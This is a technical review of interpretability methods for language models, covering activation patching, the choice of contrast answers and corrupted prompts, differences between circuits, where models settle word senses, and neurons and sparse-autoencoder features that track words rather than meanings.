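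When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the right answer, patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and the first "Mary" instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three name movers. They suggest that patching with the first corruption traces which name is the answer, while patching with the second traces the names themselves. This resembles the difference between changing the cue for "soft" and changing the word itself.

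Zhang and Nanda also compared word replacement to adding random noise to the model's representation of the words. Adding noise removes the need for a contrast partner in the corrupted prompt, but the logit difference still requires a second answer. The noisy prompt doesn't supply one, so they used the answer from the corresponding word replacement.

Noise also disrupted the model in ways that word replacement did not. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention on average to the right name. After a replacement they behaved normally, with the names' roles reversed, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. In a separate test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 that was barely visible with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever the prompts allow it, so a study of antonyms can't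 easily avoid choosing a second word.

### One partner, several or the whole output

A measure can use one partner, combine several, or compare the model's entire output.

A single partner gives the most specific result. Yin and Neubig (2022) illustrate this in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". They measured which words in the prompt made "barking" more likely than a chosen alternative. The important word was "dog" when the alternative was "crying", but "stop" when it was "walking", since people are more likely to want to stop something unpleasant. Both results are correct, but neither fully explains why the model predicted "barking".

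The drawback is that a logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer has become less likely. Head C, for example, does nothing to make "hard" or "loud" more likely, but it receives a third or more of the credit for both.

Combining partners helps to find what they have in common. The simplest way is to average the logits of "hard" and "loud" and subtract the logit of "soft", which gives the last column of the table for the three heads. Tuomi does something similar with corrupted prompts. To isolate the idea of food in "hot dog", it compares the phrase with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" and averages the three differences. Anger, size and being a pet each appear in only one comparison, so averaging weakens them, while being edible distinguishes "hot dog" from all three.

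The same cancellation is harmful when a researcher is studying the difference between partners, because averaging over "hard" and "loud" removes whatever chooses between them while keeping whatever produces opposites. In that case, the researcher should report the two partners separately or report their difference alongside their average.

Another option is to add the probabilities of "hard" and "loud" and take the logarithm of the sum. This treats either answer as correct, which suits the question "What is the opposite of soft?" when there is no cue. However, head B's score depends on the answers' starting logits. If "hard" and "loud" begin with equal logits, a patch that adds 1 to "hard" and subtracts 1 from "loud" raises the measure by 0.43. If "hard" already leads by 4, the same patch raises it by 0.98.

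A measure based on the probability of one answer can miss components that lower it. Zhang and Nanda found this with two heads that make the right name less likely. In one experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the cutoff for counting a head as important, but the logit difference did detect that head. With a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names, the right name's probability was 0.0005 and the probability measure missed both heads. A study of "loud" could miss Head B in the same way, since "loud" is a very unlikely answer to "The opposite of new is".

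Researchers don't need to choose a contrast partner if they measure the whole output. In their patching experiments, Scott and colleagues counted how many of the ten most likely next words after a patch were also among the ten most likely for the source sentence, which supplied the activation. They also divided the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions by the divergence between the patched and source predictions. This ratio is near zero if the patch has almost no effect and grows without limit as the patched predictions approach those of the source.

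This works well for finding any effect of a word's sense, including effects a researcher wouldn't think to measure. But it can't show whether the patch made the model more likely to answer "heavy" or only changed the grammar of what comes next. The count of shared words also needs a baseline, because the selection rule allowed the two sentences to share almost four of their top ten predictions before any patching.

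The most informative measurements for a study of contrast partners are the separate logits of both partners and of the word itself, together with one measure of the whole output. If a patch changes the whole output a great deal but barely changes the three logits, it has affected something other than the choice of an opposite.

### Two corruptions for one circuit

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) show in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* how a second corrupted prompt can help interpret a component. They studied how models choose between singular and plural pronouns in sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely continuation.

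One corrupted prompt replaced "sister" with "bike". The verbs in the test sentences don't suit objects, so the model should now refer only to Mary. The other replaced "and" with "with", which makes people less inclined to treat two things as a group. "With" can also introduce a tool, as in "saw Mary with a telescope". Dang and colleagues note that it is strictly a preposition and that they used it only where it acts like a conjunction. An ambiguous word in a corrupted prompt needs a fixed sense too.

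Dang and colleagues found a head in layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B that passes on information about which people or things form a group. In "Mary and her sister", the head attended to the whole phrase. In "Mary and her bike", it attended to the phrase only as far as "her". In "Mary with her sister", it attended to "Mary" and "with" and almost ignored "sister". The "bike" prompt alone might have suggested that the head distinguishes people from objects, and the "with" prompt alone that it detects "and". Together, the results support the hypothesis that it represents the group.

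They scored patches by the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun. Because they copied corrupted activations into the clean run, that probability started high and had room to fall. But the measure includes no alternative answer, so a fall in the probability of "them" does not show whether probability moved to "her" or to words that aren't pronouns. They also describe one circuit rather than a separate circuit for each corruption, so the study shows the value of using two corruptions but does not measure how much the resulting circuits would differ.

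### Evidence that the mechanism stays the same

The best evidence against a large effect of the corrupted prompt comes from protein language models, which process the chain of amino acids in a protein much as ordinary language models process words. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026) studied proteins in which a segment appears twice. They hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to predict it from the other copy.

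They corrupted the copy that contained the answer in four ways and compared the resulting circuits in the model ESM-3. The first method replaced every amino acid in the copy with its closest biochemical match. The second replaced half of them with very dissimilar ones. The third shuffled the segment, and the fourth hid it completely. For each method, they added components in order of importance until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 85%.

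The circuits differed mainly in size. Replacement with close matches gave the smallest circuits, and most of their components also appeared in the larger circuits from the other methods. Circuits worked about equally well when Pomerants and colleagues tested them with a different corruption from the one used to find them. They conclude that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism it describes.

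Some of this overlap was almost unavoidable, since the main circuits included nearly all of the model's MLPs. Comparing individual neurons was a stricter test. The researchers used close matches to select under 3% of the neurons in each layer, then repeated the search with shuffled segments and found 83% of those neurons again. The figure was 73.5% for neurons linked to biological properties, which the choice of close matches might have favoured.

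This is good evidence that different ways of removing the same information can lead to the same circuit. For "soft", the equivalent test would compare "The opposite of new is" with "The opposite of rich is", both of which remove "soft" and its opposites. If those two prompts gave very different circuits, the difference would probably come from a flaw in the method.

Changing the partner from "hard" to "loud" is a larger step than the change in the protein study because it changes the right answer. The protein study kept the same right answer and measured its log-probability throughout. It therefore gives a reason to expect a shared core for the two partners, but it doesn't test whether the components that determine which partner the model predicts would also be shared.

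### Evidence that circuits vary widely

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The study repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the task with John and Mary, varying seven aspects of the analysis, including the measure and the corrupted prompts. All the options came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

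Part of this disagreement reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so even if the smallest lay entirely inside the largest, their overlap would be 0.1%. Pomerants and colleagues reduced this problem by also measuring how much of one circuit the other contained.

Mahale also converted each circuit into a short standard statement about its size and the layers that mattered most. The statements from two randomly chosen analyses differed 73% of the time. Using the same measure reduced this to 59%, the largest improvement from fixing any one choice. Using the same kind of corrupted prompt reduced it only to 71%. When Mahale held circuit size constant and ignored it in the statements, 27% of pairs still differed on whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most.

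The corrupted prompts affected circuit size more than the measure did. The interaction between the corrupted prompts and the method of replacing activations accounted for 79% of the variation in size, compared with 0.7% for the measure. The protein study also found that the corruption changed circuit size, but the two studies disagree about how much of the mechanism stays the same. The measure may explain some of this disagreement, since Pomerants and colleagues used only one.

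Mahale's ranking of the choices is less certain than the finding that the circuits disagree overall. The selection rule rejected 68% of the analyses that used the logit difference but almost none that used a measure called comprehensiveness, so the surviving circuits are not a balanced sample. The study also covers only one small model and one task. It still shows that two published circuits can differ greatly even when they describe the same behaviour, so a mismatch between the circuits for "hard" and "loud" would prove little by itself.

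### No direct test of one word with two partners

No circuit study tries both partners of one word, so the closest result comes from Yin and Neubig's work on GPT-2. For each target word, they took 500 sentences and compared the target with 10,000 alternatives. They then grouped the alternatives by which words in the sentences mattered to the comparison.

For the target "black", one group was mostly colours, such as "white", "red" and "green", though it also included "African". Another was mostly nationalities and places, such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian". The two groups match two senses of "black", and GPT-2 relied on different parts of the sentences to rule out each group.

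The finding supports the idea that changing the partner changes the explanation, but it concerns input words, not model components, and different input words could pass through the same heads. Yin and Neubig also chose sentences at random, without fixing the sense of "black", so the groups don't show what would happen within a single sense.

A direct test for "soft" would take fairly little work. The researcher would use the same clean and corrupted prompts for both partners, "hard" and "loud", and save the logits of all three words after every patch. A second experiment would keep the answer pair and change only the corrupted prompt, which would separate the partner's role in the answer pair from its role in the corrupted prompt.

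The test would also need to account for chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability caused by changing the sample of prompts from instability caused by changing the corruption. For "soft", the researcher could search for the "hard" circuit several times, using a different sample of prompts each time, then do the same for "loud". If a "hard" circuit differs from a "loud" circuit no more than two "hard" circuits differ from each other, the results give no reason to think that the partner matters.

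## Finding where the model settles the sense

The result of a patch also depends on its layer. In the first layers, a model's vector at "light" represents little more than the word itself. Attention heads gradually add information from the cue, and the vector may come to represent one sense more strongly than the other.

Suppose a researcher copies the vectors at both occurrences of "light" in "The suitcase is light. The opposite of light is" into the two positions of "new" in "The thing is new. The opposite of new is". Vectors from an early layer should raise the logits of both "heavy" and "dark", because neither the vectors nor the new prompt indicates which sense of "light" is meant. Vectors from a later layer may raise only "heavy". Patching only early layers could therefore cause a false merge, since both opposites would seem to depend on the same components. Patching only late layers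 could cause a false split, since any components that the two opposites share may come before the patched layers.

The receiving prompt must not contain "suitcase". If it did, later layers could use the noun to determine the sense after the patch, and the model would favour "heavy" even when the patch was early.

No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction with two contrast partners, but several have looked for the heads and layers that separate a word's senses. A researcher needs to know where this separation happens before deciding where to patch.

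### Heads that attend to the cue

Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that connect an ambiguous noun to its cue, such as "lamb" to "marinated". They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

To measure how well a model separates senses, the researchers calculated the cosine distance between its vectors for the ambiguous word in each pair of RAW-C sentences. This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in people's relatedness ratings that the distances explain. R² was 0.15 for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, 0.524 for Pythia-410M and 0.598 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which did best. The equivalent figure for people was 0.64. Pythia-410M reached 92% of the largest model's score with about 3% of its parameters,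 so they studied it in detail alongside Pythia-14M.

They tracked how much each head attended from the noun to the cue during training and looked for heads where this attention rose along with R². Heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 stood out among the 24 heads in Pythia-14M. By the end of training, an average of 76% of head 2's attention from the noun went to the cue. Pythia-410M had more candidates, mostly in its first four layers.

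Rivière and Trott then used three stress tests to separate heads that recognise cues from heads that simply attend to the previous token.

The first test compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to previous tokens in general. Both heads in Pythia-14M favoured the cue at some point in training, but only head 2 still did at the end. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed the test.

When the cue no longer came directly before the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mostly to "of". Head 2 had passed the previous test and had shown the strongest attention to the cue, but it was therefore mainly tracking position.

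The last test changed the cue's part of speech, as in "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained". Pythia-14M used almost entirely separate heads for verb and noun cues, mostly in layer 6, and few of them were among the original candidates. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the cue whatever its part of speech, and one in layer 1 passed all three tests.

To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott disabled them by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. As a control, they disabled other heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, disabling the candidate heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original R² than disabling the controls. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss of R² was only 0.001 when averaged over all layers, and there was none at layer 24, where R² was highest. The effect may be small there because other heads do the same job.

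The ablations in Pythia-14M used only the original sentences, in which a head that attends to the previous token can deliver the cue, so their large effect doesn't show that the model's heads recognise cues. Disabling head 1 did more damage early in training, while disabling head 2, the positional one, did more damage later. If a study of "light" always puts the cue in the same place, a positional head could appear in the circuits for both "heavy" and "dark" and look like a shared mechanism for choosing senses.

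These heads also appear in different layers in different copies of the same model. Across nine versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random starting weights, the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

### Distances between the two senses

The R² measure compares vectors and doesn't show what a model predicts. Scott and colleagues measured both vectors and predictions in three models. At each layer, they calculated the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences that use the word in different senses. The table gives the results for homonyms, as means for GPT-2 Small and medians for the larger models.

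| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. The researchers tracked the predictions with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions grew throughout the network. In GPT-2 Small, its mean rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

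These results are compatible because cosine distance depends on every direction in the vectors, while a prediction depends only on the directions that affect the logits. Two vectors can become more alike overall while their remaining difference has more influence on the next word. The model therefore doesn't necessarily settle the sense where the distance peaks, or discard it when the distance falls. In GPT-2 Small, the distance between the logits never fell.

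The rise and fall may also have little to do with ambiguity. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, these distances were smaller at every layer, but they also rose, from 0.113 to 0.223, and then fell to 0.190. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models process right and wrong answers. A better control would keep a word's sense the same and change the words around it, as RAW-C does. The control also left out predictions, so it doesn't show whether the growing divergence in predictions is specific to ambiguous words.

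In another experiment, Scott and colleagues set one layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the difference between the sentences remained in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of it. In Llama, the distance between vectors fell by only 4% to 14%, while the divergence between predictions fell by at least 95%. They found no clear explanation for the contrast. Zeroing a layer can also remove information about grammar and the word's identity, so these results don't show where the model settles the sense.

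### A late patch that could hardly fail

Scott and colleagues' patching experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which describes the pattern they found as causally established.

They replaced the entire residual stream vector at the ambiguous word with its vector from the other sentence. For homonyms, the average overlap between the patched top ten predictions and those of the sentence that supplied the vector was as follows, with ranges covering the two directions of patching:

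| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The meaning of these figures depends on where in the sentence Scott and colleagues read the model's predictions, which they don't state. In one of their sentences, "The steep bank holds the water", a patch at "bank" in the last layer could not affect the prediction after "water", because no attention heads remain to carry the change forward. Late patches had the largest effect, so the researchers almost certainly read the predictions at "bank" itself.

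A late patch at that position will almost always replace the prediction, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there. This happens whatever the vector represents, and swapping the vectors of two unrelated words would have the same result. An overlap of 95% in the late layers is therefore not evidence that those layers represent the word's sense.

The rise between the early and middle layers is more informative because the patch could have failed there. It suggests that by the middle layers, the vector at the word contains most of the context that determines the next word. But this context includes much more than the sense. For example, "can" is a noun in "The metal can" and a verb in "Yes I can", so the two phrases continue differently for grammatical reasons.

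In some pairs, as with "The small light package", the words before the ambiguous word don't determine its sense. A patch at "pen" between "The blue pen writes very smoothly" and "The large pen holds many pigs" transfers only the difference between "blue" and "large".

The filter may have missed such cases because it probably compared predictions later in the sentence. A comparison at "pen" would have rejected the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", since the predictions there are identical.

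### How information moves between positions

Measuring the answer at a later token makes late patches more informative, because the model must first move the information to that token. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) did this with three simple tasks in Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the vectors at the prompt's keywords often changed the answer up to a certain layer, but rarely in later layers. That layer varied with the task and the model.

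*For What Reason?* (2026) found that patching the word "so" or "yet" in the early and middle layers of a LLaMA model could reverse the answer. Patching the prompt's final token had little effect in the lower layers but began to reverse the answer around layer 15.

The handover from a statement's tokens to later tokens can differ greatly between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) copied vectors from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how much of the fine-tuning's effect this reproduced. In OLMo 2, vectors at the statement's tokens reproduced 22% of the effect at layer 10, 82% at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. At layer 20, the final token alone reproduced 89%. In Apertus, the statement's tokens never reproduced more than 23%, while the tokens after it reproduced 96% at layer 10.

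The model might therefore never represent the sense of "light" mainly at that word. It could instead carry information from "suitcase" and "light" separately to a later token and combine it there. A researcher who patched only "light" would then find a weak effect in every layer, even if the model uses the cue correctly.

Patching the final token alone can also mislead. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) copied the final token's vector between prompts that gave an image and a question in different orders. Recovery was low before layer 17, rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. The rise shows where the useful information arrives, but the plateau adds little, for the same reason that the late patches at "bank" add little.

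### When later tokens read the word too early

A model can also settle a word's sense too late to use it. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) proposed this explanation in *Racing Thoughts* for a mistake by Google's Gemini. After a prompt about John going fishing and walking to the bank, Gemini treated "bank" as a riverbank. But when the user then asked whether John could make an ATM transaction at this bank, Gemini answered yes.

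They called the problem a race condition, a term from computing for a fault that arises when parallel processes finish in the wrong order. While the vector at "bank" takes in information from "fishing", the question's tokens take in information from "bank". If they take it in at layer 10, but "bank" doesn't represent a riverbank until layer 25, they receive the wrong sense. The question's tokens can't correct this at layer 11, because the output of layer 25 doesn't exist yet.

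The main experiments tested Gemma-2-9b on 20 ambiguous words. In one prompt, the speaker has a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the question is "Is it a geographical feature?" To be counted as correct, the model had to answer yes to this question and no to "Is it a financial institution?" Accuracy fell sharply when up to five unrelated sentences were added to the prompt.

The model's answer became detectable at the final token around layer 20, about halfway through the network. Blocking attention to the cue reduced accuracy only when the block was applied in the first half of the network. However, the block stopped every other token from attending to the cue, so this result doesn't show that the information passed through "bank" on its way to the answer.

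Patching "bank" gives more direct evidence. Copying its vector from a prompt without the unrelated sentences into one with them raised accuracy. So did backpatching, which takes a word's vector from a late layer and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run on the same prompt. Holding the inserted vector fixed through the layers in between worked about as well, which suggests the benefit came from having the sense available sooner rather than from extra processing.

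The size of the benefit is harder to judge. For each pair of questions, Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any of them worked. Random noise helped much less under a similar search, but the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the original values. That is probably a much smaller change than inserting a vector from a distant layer. A fairer control would insert a late vector from a prompt with the opposite cue.

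*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) used a control of this kind for two-step reasoning questions, comparing backpatching with inserting a vector from a prompt that had a different answer. Moving the vector from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 7.7 percentage points in one run and 2.8 in another. Moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 beat the control by 1.4 points and then by 8.8. The study concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second step. This is a reason not to use backpatching to locate the layer where a model settles a word's sense, though it doesn't disprove the race-condition account, which concerns a different task.

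No published study appears to have repeated the ambiguous-word test on newer models. As a remedy, Lepori and colleagues suggested letting the early layers of later tokens use the late-layer vectors of earlier ones. The closest follow-up, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), tested something similar in models that pass each token through the same layers four times. After some adaptation, the models could skip the first three passes for a new token and use the fully processed vectors of earlier tokens. On the 68% of tokens in a maths test where the full model was confident, the shortened version made the same prediction 99.8% of the time. This shows that the models can use those vectors effectively when processing a new token, but the experiment did not involve ambiguous words.

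If the account is right, a model that answers "dark" for a light suitcase may use the same mechanism as when it answers "heavy", but finish a few layers too late. Researchers can still reasonably drop such prompts when searching for a circuit, but they shouldn't assume that the wrong answers come from a different one.

### A sweep over layers and positions

To find where the sense is at each stage, a researcher can patch one layer and one position at a time between two prompts that differ only in the cue, such as the "suitcase" and "room" prompts for "light". Each patch copies the whole residual stream vector from the "suitcase" run into the "room" run, and the researcher then measures the lead of "heavy" over "dark" at the final token. In the invented grid used earlier, this lead was 3 with "suitcase" and −2 with "room", so recovery is the new lead plus 2, divided by 5.

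The results for a 24-layer model might look like this:

| After layer | "suitcase" | First "light" | Second "light" | Final "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

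The design determines the values in the top and bottom rows. Replacing "room" with "suitcase" at the input recreates the clean prompt, and replacing the final token's last vector recreates the clean answer. Any other values in those rows would indicate a programming error.

The rows between them show the sense moving from the noun to the final token. In this example, the noun carries it until about layer 4, the second "light" carries most of it around layer 12, and the final token has it by layer 20. A simple rule is to record the last layer at which the noun alone recovers at least 90% and the first at which the final token alone does, which here gives a range of layers 4 to 20.

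A full sweep should include every token from the cue onwards, since "opposite" or "of" could also carry the sense. If no single position has high recovery at some layer, the researcher can patch several positions together to see whether the information is spread among them. It also helps to plot each pair of prompts separately, because averaging will make a sudden handover look gradual if it happens at a different layer for each pair.

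The researcher should repeat the sweep on the control prompts that replace "light" with "new". If the lead of "heavy" over "dark" shifts by as much and in the same layers, the first sweep probably located an association between suitcases and weight.

The researcher can then copy the vectors at "light" into the neutral prompt about a thing that is new and record the logits of "heavy" and "dark" separately. If the model settles the sense at "light", then after some layer, vectors from the "suitcase" prompt should mainly raise the logit of "heavy", and vectors from the "room" prompt should mainly raise that of "dark". If both logits rise together at every layer, the model probably combines the word with its cue at a later token, and the search for the components that determine the sense should start there.

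## Separating units that track the word from units that track its meaning

Patching can show that a neuron helps a model give "heavy" as the opposite of "light", but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to. The neuron would look the same in a circuit diagram whether it responded to low weight, to the word "light" in any sense, or to almost every adjective.

A neuron that is active on both senses of "bank" may store two concepts in superposition or only register the word. Testing the neuron on other words can help distinguish these cases. It should also respond to "lender" and "riverside" if it stores both concepts, but to neither if it only registers the word.

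Ait Hou and Hwa built a study around this comparison. They conclude that much of what researchers attribute to superposition comes from shared words.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

The study covers 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of 37,176 sentences in which people have labelled words with their dictionary senses. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa chose two clearly different senses and formed four kinds of sentence pair:

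| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (rivers) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and an unrelated word |

For each pair of sentences, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the target word in both sentences, then measured how similar the two sets were, mainly with cosine similarity. In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word were more similar on average than pairs that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning.

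The lexical contribution ratio compares this gap with the full range of similarity:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither)

For LLaMA-2-70B, R is 0.45. The numerator is 0.041, so the full range is 0.041 / 0.45, or about 0.09.

Suppose that sharing a word adds W to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and sharing both adds W + M. Then the ratio is R = (W − M) / (W + M), which is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally and 1 when meaning adds nothing. This differs from the word's share of the overlap, which is W / (W + M). For LLaMA-2-70B, W is about 0.066 and M about 0.025, so the word's share is nearly three quarters.

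This interpretation requires the two effects to be additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction between them of less than 0.04 in every model. They treat that as small, but an interaction near 0.04 would be large relative to a range of 0.09.

### Why the ratio starts high

The ratio R falls with depth, from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and from 0.91 to a minimum of 0.25 in LLaMA-2-13B. It starts high because the model's input vector for "bank" is the same for every sense of the word. GPT-2's R is already 0.71 when calculated from the input vectors alone.

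Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit this overlap from the input, because the ratio is higher in the first layer than in the input in all six decoders they compared. But GPT-2's ratio rises only from 0.713 in the input to 0.735 in the first layer, then drops to 0.629 in the second. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, the ratio never exceeds the input's. The results mostly fit a simpler account, in which a model starts with the word and gradually adds context.

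The design also biases the results toward units that track the word, in two ways. First, same-word pairs repeat the word exactly, whereas synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Second, the sentences come from ordinary text, where the cue to the word's sense often comes after the word. A decoder has not yet processed that cue when it reaches the word, so its neurons will appear insensitive to the sense. This may partly explain why BERT and ELECTRA have lower ratios (0.21 and 0.25) than GPT-2, a decoder of similar size.

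A model's vectors can still encode a word's sense when their cosine similarity is high. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few very large dimensions can dominate the measure and hide other structure in the vectors.

The ordering appears robust, since it held at every layer when Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in three models. GPT-2's ratio was much higher in that test, falling from 0.98 to 0.57, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the words and sentences.

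### Scoring individual neurons

The ratio describes whole layers. To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

A neuron's score is |μ_A − μ_B| / σ, where μ_A and μ_B are its mean activations in sentences with sense A and sense B, and σ is the typical spread of its activations within a sense. A neuron that averages 1.2 in sentences about loans and 0.4 in sentences about rivers, with a spread of 0.3, scores 2.7. One that averages 0.9 and 0.8, with a spread of 0.4, scores 0.25.

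Neurons that score above 2 count as sense-selective. Those that score below 0.5 count as sense-blind if their activation is above the median. The rest have no label. In GPT-2, 0.7% to 0.9% of the neurons in each layer were sense-selective.

The labels are noisy because each sense had only about ten sentences on average, and some had five. If activations follow a bell curve, then with ten sentences per sense, a neuron with no preference will score above 0.5 about 28% of the time and almost never above 2. With five sentences per sense, it will score above 2 about 1.3% of the time. That rate is higher than the share of GPT-2 neurons that the study labelled sense-selective, so the label is unreliable for words with so few examples.

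Ait Hou and Hwa also searched for word-tracking neurons without using sense labels. They ranked neurons by how consistently each one responded to a word and how much more it responded to that word than to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the top-ranked neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective, well below the rate for neurons in general. This supports the idea that many neurons track a word regardless of its meaning.

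Sense-blind neurons may still carry some information about sense. A simple classifier identified a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons and 41.9% from sense-blind neurons. If the neurons were chosen using the same sentences the classifier was tested on, part of that gap is a result of how they were chosen.

The gap was much smaller in a test on 20 nouns. Accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3% with all of them and 83.6% with sense-blind ones. Neurons that individually carry little information about the sense can carry a lot together, so the sense-blind units in a circuit may still help determine the sense.

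### What happens when the neurons are removed

To test what the neurons do, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced each neuron's activation at the target word with its average across the dataset. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group. The table shows the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text worse.

| Neurons removed | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
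|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Sentences with sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The average difference for the two selective groups is 6.6 times that for sense-blind neurons, which Ait Hou and Hwa take as evidence that selective neurons target one sense. But most of this comes from the group selective for sense B, and the ratio for the sense A group is less than three. Removing random neurons also changed perplexity on sense A more than removing the neurons selective for sense A did, and it affected the two senses more unevenly than removing sense-blind neurons did. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish sense-blind neurons from randomly chosen ones.

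The difference between the groups is also smaller in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as removing the other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Ait Hou and Hwa tested ten words individually, including "light". Removing the sense-selective neurons for "light" in layer 6 was 12 times as targeted as removing sense-blind ones. But the study included only nouns and verbs, so this result doesn't cover the adjective "light", which contrasts with "heavy" and "dark".

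The practical gains would make little difference to most users. ROME edits MLP weights to change what a model predicts about a fact. When Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change one sense of a word, an edit restricted to selective neurons scored 0.540 for leaving the other sense alone, compared with 0.519 for the standard edit and 0.512 for an edit restricted to sense-blind neurons. The improvement over the standard edit is statistically significant (p = 0.002).

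### The work that word-tracking units do

A model has to register the word "light" before it can produce either of its opposites. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons probably hold this early representation, and argue only that researchers shouldn't count them as evidence of superposition. Removing 142 of GPT-2's 36,864 MLP neurons would not necessarily reveal their role, because information about the word is spread widely. Every group of neurons identified the word with roughly 85% accuracy.

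Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They deleted SAE features that respond to one word and its variants, which significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. Deletions in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

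The effect depended on the SAE as well as the model. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the word almost always returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions. Cho and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a feature's causal role will be the same in another family of SAEs.

This matters when choosing an answer pair because a feature that changes only the logit of "soft", like the invented head C, could appear in the circuits for both "hard" and "loud" without affecting the choice between those two words.

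### Word senses in sparse autoencoders

Researchers often build circuits from SAE features instead of neurons, but Ait Hou and Hwa found that many features do not separate a word's senses either. Of the features active on the study's ambiguous words, between 18% and 36% were sense-blind, depending on the layer and model. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for instance, a word activated about 19 features on average, of which about three were sense-blind. Using an SAE with four times as many features made little difference.

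The most striking example is feature 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2. It responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", doesn't fit this behavior.

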